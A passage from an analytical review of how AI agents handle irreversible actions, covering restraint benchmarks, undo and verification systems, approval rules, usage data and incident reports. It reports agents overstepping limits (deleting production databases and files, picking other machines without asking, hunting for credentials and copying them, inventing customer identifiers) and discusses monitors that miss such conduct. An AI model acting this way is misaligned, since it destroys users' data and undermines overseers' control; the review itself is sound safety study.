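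The new training probably accounts for part of this improvement, but these scores can't show how much. OpenAI first described it for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored five points higher than GPT-5.1-Codex. The models also differ in other ways, and the score had already risen four points between the two earlier models. GPT-5.2-Codex had the same kind of training and scored only one point higher than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line tool so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits before proceeding.

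The evaluation closely resembles the training, so a high score is better evidence about conflicting edits than about other ways to lose data. GPT-5.2-Codex's score of 0.76 does not mean that it destroys data in 24% of ordinary sessions. OpenAI doesn't report how many test cases it used or how severe the failures were, so users can't learn from the score whether the typical loss is one line of code or a whole project.

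OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds a harder test. After a long task in a workspace that others are also changing, the agent has to reverse its own changes and leave everyone else's intact. Waghmare and Sufi's database test, in which removing a table also destroyed another person's row, shows why this is difficult. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking did much better than earlier models on the long task and about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on the original evaluation.

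### Analyses that should stop

A bad result halfway through a task can also be a reason to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* tests whether agents respond to such results when they analyse factory data. Its 97 tasks use Lean Six Sigma, a quality-control method with explicit rules about which analysis may follow which. For example, an engineer who wants to know why parts vary in size must first check the measuring gauge. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation in the study, or distinguishes fewer than five categories of part, the later analysis is worthless.

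At each such point, the agent must continue, switch to another analysis or stop. The researchers varied the data so that the right choice at the same point in the same workflow was sometimes to continue and sometimes to switch or stop. Thirteen recent models chose correctly in 92% of the cases where they should have continued, but in only 19% of the cases where they should have switched or stopped. No model exceeded 25% in the latter cases.

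Poor arithmetic does not explain most of this gap. In 272 decisions that called for diverting or stopping, the agent had reported the relevant figures and the scoring program had confirmed them. The agent still took the wrong route in 201 of these. In 174 of those, it had recorded the figures that ruled out the next analysis before running it.

Diverting was especially hard for the models. In one common case, a production process is unstable, and an engineer should look for the cause before calculating how well the process meets its specifications. In 234 first attempts at tasks of this kind, the models completed the proper detour only six times and calculated the forbidden figures 216 times.

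The scoring is strict, however. A forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report, although an unnecessary calculation in a sandbox does no harm. Independent experts therefore reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the models without knowing which model had written each one. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases that called for diverting or stopping (uncertainty range 31% to 61%). In the same sample, the accuracy gap between cases that called for going on and cases that called for holding back was 73 points by the automatic score and 25 points by the experts' judgement. The experts' figure is the better one for predicting irreversible mistakes, because a factory acts on the reports and not on the calculations behind them.

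The researchers also tested whether agents carried on because they thought the task required a finished analysis. In one condition, the instructions stated that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that an invalid continuation earned no credit. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions to hold back rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on decisions to go on fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on decisions to hold back, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not improve.

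In a follow-up experiment on 32 tasks, a plain statement of the statistical rules helped DeepSeek V4 Pro, which correctly held back 25 percentage points more often and correctly proceeded about as often as before. With the same statement, GPT-6 Astra correctly proceeded 42 points less often, and no single wording worked for both models.

Agents did much better on 16 further tasks in genetics. When the instructions set out a full protocol, three OpenAI models held back correctly in 22, 23 and 17 of 24 decisions. When the researchers kept the numerical thresholds but removed the statement of what follows from a failed check, correct decisions on first attempts fell from 20 to 17 of 24. On one check of whether a difference in ancestry between groups had distorted the result, they fell from four of six to none. The samples are small, but some of these models seem to follow a rule more reliably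 when the instructions state its consequence.

### How much depends on the model

The study by Zhao and colleagues provides the strongest evidence about tools because they assigned the search results themselves. Many of the earlier agents stopped when the search listed a second match instead of only counting it. The newest models stopped without the list, but they still needed some sign that a second record existed. A company that runs such agents can reduce mistakes by repairing its search tools, without waiting for a better model.

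Better tools would not prevent failures in which the agent already had the evidence. These were most of the failures Liu and colleagues found in tasks where the problem appeared during the work, and many of the failures in DMAIC-Bench. To avoid them, the model has to change its plan when a result calls for it, and models differ in how well they do this.

The same model can be careful in one setting and careless in another. GPT-6 Astra never acted when a search counted a second reservation, yet with the standard instructions it held back correctly in only 23% of the relevant factory decisions. This may be because cancelling a reservation obviously harms someone, while running an extra calculation seems harmless. It may also be because the factory tasks require a finished report, although permission to stop did not solve the problem for most models. Neither study tests these explanations directly.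 Whatever the reason, it would be unwise to infer from an agent's care with customer records that it will also be careful with a production line or a database.

Tests need to cover the operator's instructions as well as the model. One added line changed the earlier agents' behaviour in the reservation tasks by 45 points, and permission to stop changed GPT-6 Astra's by 56 points. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI moved its rules on when an agent should ask for confirmation into the system message and let API developers adapt them. Two companies using the same model may therefore see it behave differently at the commit step.

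None of these experiments compares the same agent under simulated and real consequences. Liu and colleagues found similar refusal rates for tasks with and without a change, which suggests that agents may not react strongly to stakes. If so, a sandbox would be a fair guide to their inclinations. But this is weak evidence, because both kinds of task were simulated. The genetics tasks suggest that agents do react to stakes, since stating the consequences seemed to matter there.

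An agent's failure rate in use will differ from its rate in tests, even if it behaves identically in both, because researchers fill their tests with tasks designed to expose failures. Half of the tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark call for restraint, and the average model wrongly went ahead in 22% of those. If an agent did the same in an office where only one request in a hundred called for restraint, it would make this kind of mistake in about one request in 450. An office would need to know its own rate of such requests to do this calculation properly.

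The proof about searches that hide a second record applies to every agent, whatever the stakes. So before the agent handles any real requests, an operator can check for the problem by searching for two customers who share a name.

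## Experiments with approval, checking and undo

An operator who can repair a search tool can also change what happens when the agent makes a mistake. Another way to address the problem with best-of-k scores may therefore be to keep the score and change the environment.

In the flight example, if the cancellation waits in a queue until a checker has seen the whole plan, nine bad drafts out of ten do the traveller no harm. Holding actions back can also stop mistakes that no evaluator thought to measure, and a company can keep this safeguard when it replaces the model. If every commit step had to pass a reliable check first, best-of-k scores would again predict the results users get.

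Few agent systems are close to this. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

### Holding actions back and reversing them

A dry run works out what an action would do without doing it. A staging copy lets the agent change a duplicate of the data, and someone inspects the changes before applying them to the original or discarding them. The duplicate goes out of date as soon as anyone changes the original, and it can't show how a customer will answer an email. If the agent sends personal data to an outside service while working on the copy, discarding the copy doesn't retrieve the data.

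Delayed execution holds the real action so that somebody can cancel it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and decides when each effect becomes final. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. The reservations go through at once, and the agent gets the providers' real responses. The software holds the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If every reservation succeeds, the software sends the email. If the flight reservation fails, the software discards the email and cancels the other reservations in reverse order.

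In a test with emails, the software held back all 500 invalid messages and sent all 500 valid ones. This works only if a developer has labelled the email tool as irreversible. The software cannot undo an email once it is sent. Waiting can also lose a booking, because the seat is not reserved while the request is in the queue.

The cancellations in the example are compensating transactions, which are actions that reverse the effects of earlier ones. *POLAR* (2026) traces the method to the Saga pattern, published in 1987, and describes two agent systems that use it. SagaLLM prepares the undo steps when it plans the work, while STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for a separate undo agent. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) removes the language model from recovery. It logs actions, pairs each with an undo action and reverses the latest first.

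Compensation doesn't recover the hotel's cancellation fee or reverse what other people have done in the meantime. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see a reservation before the software cancels it. A friend who saw the booking and bought theatre tickets for the same weekend still has the tickets. The same problem limits retries. The software can try several plans at once and keep the best, but if ten plans each reserve a seat, ten seats are off sale until the software releases nine.

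A snapshot, such as those that *AgentRewind* restores after a failure, saves the whole state, so restoring it can also erase work that other people have since done on the same data. Waghmare and Sufi tested four files in which a second person's edit followed the agent's. Restoring the snapshot erased both edits every time. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits changed the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged, so the agent's mistake stayed until someone dealt with it.

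Snapshots also cover only the operator's own systems. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recovery from faults, left them out of its main comparison because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared several of these methods on τ-bench's retail tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call. GPT-4.1 finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly with their full system and 16 with checkpoints that it could replay. With each of six other methods, including compensation alone, it finished at most two. The full system therefore recovered from faults about as well as checkpoints did, and its advantage lies in handling the emails, which checkpoints cannot recall.

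### Making a repeated request harmless

Some retries can be made safe without any undo. If a payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, an agent that tries again charges the customer twice. An idempotency key, which is a label on the request, prevents this. A service that receives the same label again returns the first result instead of charging again.

UndoBench creates this fault in 12 simulated workflows, including payments, database changes and support tickets. Each run is paired with one without the fault, which shows whether the agent could do the task at all. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, plain retries produced duplicate effects in 58% of runs. Among runs in which the agent could do the task, attaching keys to every request raised recovery only from 21% to 33%, because just three of the 12 services recognised the keys. When Sah and colleagues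 made all 12 services recognise them, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared.

This experiment is the best evidence for changing the environment, since the models stayed the same. But it covers only a narrow kind of mistake, the duplicate request. A key doesn't prevent a payment to the wrong person from going through the first time. The keys in this experiment also came from the task and the content of the request, so a customer who wanted two identical gift cards in one task would have received only one.

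How well a retry works also depends on when the fault occurs. If the connection failed before the service had changed anything, plain retries recovered 78% of the runs. If the fault struck halfway through a change, plain retries recovered none in the four workflows where the researchers could simulate this. Checking the state before retrying recovered 26%, all in a single workflow. In another, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt, and the agent had no permitted way to repair the damage.

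All these recovery methods need somebody to notice that something has gone wrong. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) points out that a rollback cannot catch a silent failure, in which an action takes effect in the wrong place and raises no error. This gap is serious because most failed runs in the business benchmark described earlier ended much like successes.

### Checks that run before the action

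Althoubi's remedy is a simple program that inspects an action before it runs. The study tests it on shell commands, the typed instructions that agents use to operate a computer. The checker determines whether the syntax is valid, whether the named program exists, and whether that program's help text lists the options in the command. It uses no language model and typically takes under three milliseconds.

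On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, the check caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program tests raised no false alarms. Every false alarm came from a real option that the check had failed to find in the help text. When the check returned no verdict on one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and detection did not drop.

The 95.8% depends on the benchmark's mix of errors, which Althoubi split equally among four kinds. The check caught every missing program and every syntax error but only 91.6% of the invalid options, so the figure would be 91.6% for an agent that made only invalid-option errors. The errors are also artificial, and all 42 commands that Althoubi tried from a Claude model were valid.

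The risk that a code edit silently corrupts a file depends heavily on how the agent identifies the place to change. Some agents give line numbers, while others quote the code they want to replace. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and then shifted the text, as happens when someone else adds a line. After a shift of one line, edits by line number silently corrupted the file in 99.1% of trials. Edits that required an exact match with the quoted code never did, because they either reached the right place or failed with an error the agent could read.

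Exact matching rejects many good edits, and looser matching sometimes changes the wrong place. Althoubi's guard accepts a loose match only if it is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next-best match. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. However, only 51% of single edits to altered files succeeded with the guard, compared with 98% with loose matching alone.

Neither check can tell whether an action is wise. A valid command that deletes the wrong folder passes every test.

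### Ten good actions for each bad one

Even a false-alarm rate of 10% can be costly when mistakes are rare. Suppose that an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 100 are invalid in the proportions of Althoubi's benchmark. The versions of the check would then perform as follows:

| What the check examines | Bad commands stopped, of 100 | Good commands blocked, of 9,900 | Good commands blocked per bad one stopped |
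|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, program and all options | 96 | 990 | 10.3 |
| The same, without the ambiguous options | 96 | 693 | 7.2 |
| Syntax, program and long options only | 74 | 228 | 3.1 |
| Syntax and program only | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The full check blocks about ten good commands for each bad one it stops. If only one command in 1,000 were bad, it would block about 104 good commands for each bad one it stopped. The same check therefore looks worse with a better agent, even though the check's error rates have not changed.

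Whether a ten-to-one ratio is acceptable depends on the consequences of a block. Althoubi argues that a refused command wastes only a step, because the agent can rewrite it. That is reasonable for a file edit at night with nobody waiting, but less convincing for a seat that may sell while the agent looks for another way to book it. Althoubi also suggests a compromise in which the tests without false alarms block commands and the doubtful ones only issue warnings. The agent or a person would then have to judge the warnings, and in this example about nine in ten would concern good commands.

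### A verifier that reads every proposal

A language model can check things that a fixed program cannot, such as whether an agent has confirmed a customer's identity. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on τ-bench with two small open models. In the checked version, one copy of the model planned, another proposed each action, and a third, the verifier, compared the proposal with the company's rules. The agent could revise a rejected proposal, up to a limit of three attempts. If the verifier rejected all three, the last one went ahead anyway, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of checked runs.

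The researchers counted how many runs reached the right final state, and how many did so without breaking a rule:

| Model and domain | Completed, unchecked | Completed without a violation, unchecked | Completed, checked | Completed without a violation, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
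| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals, but it barely raised the share of tasks that the agents completed within the rules. It also doubled or nearly tripled the number of tokens used. The most common violation was using invented identifiers. In one unchecked run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, got into an account and completed the task. A verifier that reads only text has trouble telling an invented identifier from a real one. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier missing from earlier tool results.

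They also conclude that agents recover badly after a rejection, but their figures make this less clear. In runs with the extra planning and checking steps, agents completed the task 21.3% of the time when there was no rejection or tool error, and 18.7% of the time when there was only a rejection. So they failed most tasks even without a rejection. The completion rate was much lower, at 7.7%, in runs with both a rejection and a tool error.

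In longer conversations, checked runs mostly caught up with unchecked ones. On airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of unchecked runs and 9.3% of checked runs after five turns. By the twentieth turn, the figures were 22.7% and 23.3%. GLM-4-9B continued to improve up to the thirtieth turn, where the checked version was about three points behind. In a separate series of retail runs with GPT-OSS-20B, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased success from 3.2% to 5.2%, but raising it further, up to 80 turns, brought no more improvement. These success rates were far below the 21% in the main experiment. The researchers attribute the difference to randomness in the simulated customer, but it seems too large for that, so the series is weak evidence about long tasks.

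The safety labels may also be unreliable. The script that assigned them found a violation in every successful unchecked run of GPT-OSS-20B, and the researchers used the same model to cross-check the script.

### Looking for evidence against an action

A verifier can do more if it is allowed to investigate. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms that the amount and the guest list are correct, but one guest had cancelled by message, and a search for supporting evidence would not find the cancellation.

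In their procedure, the agent therefore looks for reasons not to act. Before each action that changes something, it states what the action should achieve. It then lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and only then searches for evidence, using tools that change nothing. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent drops the action and drafts another.

Oh and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday applications, with the open model Qwen3.5-27B. On the harder tasks, the unchecked agent completed 58.4%, and the agent using their procedure completed 84.7%. A rival method that looks for evidence in favour of each action reached 69.8% in its developers' report and 63.5% in Oh and colleagues' reconstruction. These are averages over single runs, so the gain does not come from keeping the best of several. On WebShop, a simulated online store, success rose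 from 38.1% to 50.8%.

In an ablation, the researchers removed or changed parts of the procedure. With extended reasoning switched off, the model completed 81.6% of the harder tasks using the full procedure. The figure fell to 72.7% when the model looked for faults without first writing down its suspicions, and to 76.0% when it first listed conditions that had to hold instead. These results suggest that the procedure works because listing suspicions first commits the model to checking doubts it might otherwise drop.

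This result is much better than the verifier's on τ-bench, although the benchmarks and models differ. A plausible reason is the ability to look things up before deciding. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because a four-billion-parameter model raised its success on the harder tasks from 12.2% to 27.6%.

On three of four models, the procedure completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as the unchecked agent, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined. The most common remaining error was the agent's failure to make a required change, which is hard to catch because there is often no proposed action to examine.

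The procedure lets an action proceed if carrying it out is the only way to settle a suspicion. This rule is sensible for a possible network error but risky for irreversible actions. If the agent cannot confirm the recipient of a payment, for example, an operator should have it ask instead of proceeding.

### Asking a person

A person can approve selected steps if the agent stops to ask. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that an agent that can shop and send email through a web browser asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were mistakes in the evaluation. The rates were higher for critical actions, at 100.0% for financial transactions and for changes to access permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. The agent also paused in sensitive places, such as a bank's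 website, whenever the user stopped watching.

These figures show how often the agent asks, but not how often the user spots a mistake. If users noticed four in five of the wrong purchases they were asked to approve, about 27% of wrong purchases would go through at a confirmation rate of 91%, and 20% would at a rate of 100%. Once the agent nearly always asks, the failure rate depends mainly on how often users notice mistakes. Approval also doesn't help when the request leaves out something the user needs to know, such as that there is a second customer with the same name, or when the agent has already disclosed data before asking.

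Frequent questions probably make people less attentive, so the number of questions matters. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded benchmark runs to see where different rules would have stopped the agent:

| When the rule asks for approval | Questions in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions stopped, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
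| By how reversible the action is, and before possible leaks of data the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 |

The harmful actions came from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The last rule stopped 11 extra actions, all of which depend on counting a visit to a web page as a possible leak. With that rule, a user would answer about 1.6 questions per harmless run. Saving a copy of each eligible file before the agent added to it, so that the change could be undone, would have spared users only one of 1,904 questions. A replay can't show whether people would have answered the questions correctly.

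### Testing the agent together with its checks

Only the actions that get through the checks affect the user, so evaluators should test the agent and its checks as one system. Separate scores are not enough, partly because a safeguard can change how the agent behaves. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, for example, some agents acted more readily once they had a tool for restoring records.

The remaining failure rate depends on the mistakes that the check misses. If one command in 100 is bad and the check misses 4.2% of those, about one proposed command in 2,400 does damage. But if half of the bad commands are valid but harmful, the check misses 52% of the bad commands, and about one proposed command in 190 does damage. Letting the agent retry after a rejection does not help with valid but harmful commands, because the check accepts them at the first attempt.

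A second check helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. A verifier built on the agent's own model may misread a rule in the same way as the agent, and a person who sees only the agent's summary may approve an action for the same wrong reason the agent proposed it. To test the checks, an evaluator can run the whole system in a sandbox with them switched on and count the wrong actions that reach the simulated outside world.

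## Usage records and accident reports from deployed agents

Measuring how often agents do irreversible harm in real use requires counting both the harmful runs and all the runs in which the harm could have happened. Evaluators know the second number exactly in a sandbox because they started every run. In real use, the two counts seldom come from the same source. A model's developer can count its customers' tool calls but rarely learns what they led to, while a customer who loses a database knows only about that one failure.

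### Nearly a million tool calls

To study agents' autonomy, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made in late 2025 and early 2026 through its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Claude then estimated from each call's context whether anybody could reverse the action, whether the agent had safeguards and whether a person was involved.

About 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible. About 80% of all calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval for certain steps. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls.

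Even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, many tasks could include one, because a task can take many calls. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of 100-call tasks would contain at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992^100).

Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain tasks, however, so the true share of 100-call tasks that contain one is likely to be lower. An agent that writes to one customer usually writes to others, while an agent that edits code may never write to anyone. If one task in 25 is a mailing job in which 20 of the 100 calls send an email, and the other 24 tasks contain nothing irreversible, then irreversible actions still average 0.8% of calls, but only 4% of tasks contain one.

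Differences in task length can have the opposite effect. Anthropic points out that a sample of single calls overrepresents agents that make many calls, such as those that edit files repeatedly. For example, a company's agents might complete one programming task of 480 calls with no irreversible step, and four customer-service tasks of five calls each that all end with an email to a customer. Four of the 500 calls are irreversible, again 0.8%, but four of the five tasks contain one. A company therefore can't infer from Anthropic's figure how many of its own tasks include an irreversible step, and has to count them in its own records.

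The figure also depends on how accurately Claude classified the calls. Anthropic checked Claude's labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the customers' calls. Irreversible calls are so rare that if Claude wrongly labelled 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the 8,000 would be mistakes. Claude may also have missed some irreversible calls, since the harm an action does often depends on facts outside the call, such as whether a backup exists.

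Anthropic reports safeguard figures for all calls combined, but not for irreversible ones alone. If safeguards were as common on irreversible calls as on calls overall, about 1,600 irreversible actions in the sample would have had none. The real number may be lower because companies have the most reason to guard irreversible actions. It may also be higher, because people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Some customers may also review the agent's output later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

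Anthropic counted 0.8% of calls as irreversible, whether or not the action was a mistake, so a correct email to a customer counts the same as a mistaken one. The study did not measure how many of these actions were wrong. If one in 100 were, there would be 80 irreversible mistakes in every million calls. The 0.8% share will probably change as agents move into new kinds of work. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can often restore an earlier version of their code.

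### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic can follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own programming agent. By default, users must approve each action. New users turn off this requirement in about 20% of their sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

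Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. In its view, good oversight requires that a person be able to step in when it matters, not that they approve every action. That is reasonable for code changes the user can reverse. For an irreversible action, an interruption helps only if it comes before the commit step, which can leave very little time. The deletion at PocketOS, described below, took nine seconds. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* also mentions a developer whose Claude Code session deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds.

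The agent can also stop on its own. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, about 11% of Claude's stops were requests for approval or confirmation before an action. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Counting its questions can't show whether it is, because the count leaves out the times when Claude should have asked but went ahead.

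### A forecast made before release

OpenAI has tried to estimate the rate of harmful actions in advance. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (preview June 2026, full edition 9 July 2026), a safety report on a family of three models, includes a forecast of how the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, would behave as a coding agent inside OpenAI.

OpenAI started from records of real sessions in which its staff had used GPT-5.5 or a late test version of Sol. It cut each session off at a fixed point and had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue from there. Repeating the tool calls for real would have changed outside systems, so another model simulated the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and a database of earlier responses. This let evaluators repeat steps that nobody could repeat in the original session. A language-model monitor then read the agent's reasoning and graded its last turn for misaligned behaviour on a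 scale from 0 to 4.

The forecast concentrates on severity 3, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or switching off monitoring systems. Severity 4 requires a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not seen behaviour of that severity in Sol.

OpenAI found that Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. It charts the rates but describes them in the text only as low. In *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, thezvi reads the chart as showing a rate of 0.25% for one category, circumventing restrictions. He considers that high because he takes it to mean one coding task in 400. But the monitor graded single turns, so the risk is higher for a task with several turns. If his reading is right and turns were independent, about 5% of 20-turn sessions would contain such an action.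 Clustering would lower that share, as with Anthropic's tool calls. The figure is also not a rate of deletions, which are only one kind of severity-3 action.

One of the monitor's reports describes a mistake at the commit step. A user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. It stopped when the user objected, but by then stopping could only prevent further damage.

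### How far to trust the simulation

OpenAI tested the simulator by showing Sol pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42% of the time. With a perfect simulator that figure would be 50%, so Sol could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance. In a separate forecast for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour for GPT-5.5 differed from the real rates by a median factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a true rate of 30 in 100,000 could appear as 20 or 45. OpenAI does not give an equivalent figure for coding agents.

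Simulated deployments have an advantage over most sandbox tests. A model sometimes reasons about how an evaluator will grade it, and may then behave differently than in normal use. OpenAI found very little such reasoning in the simulated deployments, but considerably more in some other evaluations, particularly those with impossible coding tasks.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's paper on the method, treats the rate of bad behaviour in simulation as a direct prediction of the rate after release. OpenAI is more cautious in the system card, where it describes the coding results as an additional signal about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model for different work. It also could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with that model's real use because it had since changed the method.

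### The deletions in July

Shortly after the release, the investor Matt Shumer said Sol had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac, according to the technology news site Slashdot. Days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that the same model had deleted his entire production database, which his live service depended on.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gave the company's explanation on 16 July in a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports. Most often, the user had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox or automatic review of its actions. The model then tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining $HOME, a system setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and deleted the personal folder by mistake.

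This explanation fits Shumer's loss well. It does not obviously explain the loss of a production database, which would normally be stored elsewhere. Sottiaux described only the most common pattern. The command in that pattern would have passed the automatic syntax checks discussed earlier.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even in unprotected mode. OpenAI planned to steer users towards safer permission settings and to add safeguards. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a brief secondary account, lists three later measures: an instruction to Codex not to reuse system settings such as $HOME, stricter automatic checks on dangerous deletion commands, and further training against destructive behaviour. The checks are the easiest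 of these to test, since OpenAI could replay the faulty commands and see whether the checks stop them. Measuring the combined effect of all three would require a count of deletions before and after the changes.

### What the forecast got right

The simulation correctly forecast that Sol would take more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of Sol before release, the increase was about as large as in the simulation, although some of the simulated sessions started from the same internal use. In the card, OpenAI also named the deletion of important data as a possible result and advised users to supervise long coding sessions.

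The forecast was less accurate about the cause. It mainly concerns a model that exceeds its instructions, for example by choosing other machines when it cannot find the right ones. Sottiaux describes a model that tried to do something harmless but carried it out wrongly. OpenAI counts carelessness with destructive commands as misaligned, but its monitor checks the model's reasoning, which may contain nothing suspicious when the model makes this kind of mistake. Before the deletions became known, thezvi had argued that the monitor would miss bad behaviour that did not show in the reasoning.

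The claim of low absolute rates can't be checked from the public reports, because that would require both the number of deletions and the number of sessions in which Codex had full access and no sandbox. If ten users lost their files, the rate would be one in 100,000 over a million such sessions but one in 2,000 over 20,000, and "extremely rare" could describe either. Some users who lose files never report it, so the number of reports is only a minimum for the number of losses.

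OpenAI suspects that Sol takes severe actions partly because it is more persistent at high reasoning effort, and has seen stronger effects when the system prompt urges the model to keep going. OpenAI also dropped the extra cautionary instructions it had given earlier models and relied on training instead. In OpenAI's separate test of destructive actions, Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites. This makes the change in instructions a plausible contributor, but OpenAI has not published a comparison isolating its effect.

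Against the advice to supervise coding agents, thezvi objects that users increasingly don't, and that not having to is the purpose of such an agent. Anthropic's records partly support him. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually, but they also interrupt more often.

### Three reported losses

Accident reports start from a failure. The three cases in the table attracted wide attention, but the evidence behind them varies widely in quality. Jason Lemkin described the Replit deletion himself on social media, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. The account of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, comes mainly from a long post by its founder, Crane, summarised in Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). The television case rests on unnamed sources of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet.

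| Case | What the agent had to do | The damaging step | What was missing | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Change nothing during a code freeze | Deleting the production database | A technical block on changes | The data, through a rollback |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Unrelated work, during which a login failed to match | One command that deleted a storage volume | Narrow permissions and a request for confirmation | Customers' access; accounts of the data recovery conflict |
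| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Unknown | Deleting the finished edit, if an agent did it | A working backup | The raw footage, but not the edit |

In both software cases, the agent had the technical access to do something its instructions prohibited. Lemkin's code freeze meant the agent was to change nothing, but it could still write to the live database. PocketOS used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. According to SmarterX, the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. Somebody had created the token for one small job, but it carried permissions for the whole account, including deletion. The hosting service did not require confirmation or check whether the data belonged to a test system.

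SmarterX also reports that Cursor's rules and PocketOS's rules failed at the same time, which is unsurprising if both depended on the same model to follow them. According to SmarterX, Willison argues that the main lessons concern the infrastructure, not the model. A token limited to its original job would have prevented this deletion whatever the model did, but the model's search for credentials outside its task is a separate fault. OpenAI's monitor recorded similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched hidden folders for login data and copied it to another machine without permission.

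Crane's account is detailed, but he is not a neutral witness, because his company lost the data and had left the token where the agent could find it. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that he accuses Cursor of making false claims about its protection against destructive commands. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, his post also described the deletion as part of a wider pattern and cited earlier complaints that Cursor had ignored users' rules. Those complaints are evidence that this has happened before, but they don't show that it happens often.

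### What the agent wrote afterwards

Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and many news reports quoted its reply as a confession. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system and had not read the host's documentation.

The agent's explanation is not evidence of why it acted. A language model generates such an answer from the conversation, which by then included the deletion, the rules and a question from an angry user. The answer can be convincing whether or not it matches what led to the command.

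Parts of the text can still be checked against other records. SmarterX found that the rules the agent listed matched those of Cursor and PocketOS, so they were probably in its context at some point. A log of tool calls could show whether the agent had opened the documentation before it acted, but no log can confirm that it "guessed". Text the model wrote before the command would be better evidence, because neither the outcome nor the accusation could have influenced it. OpenAI's monitor uses such text, although a model's written reasoning may also leave things out.

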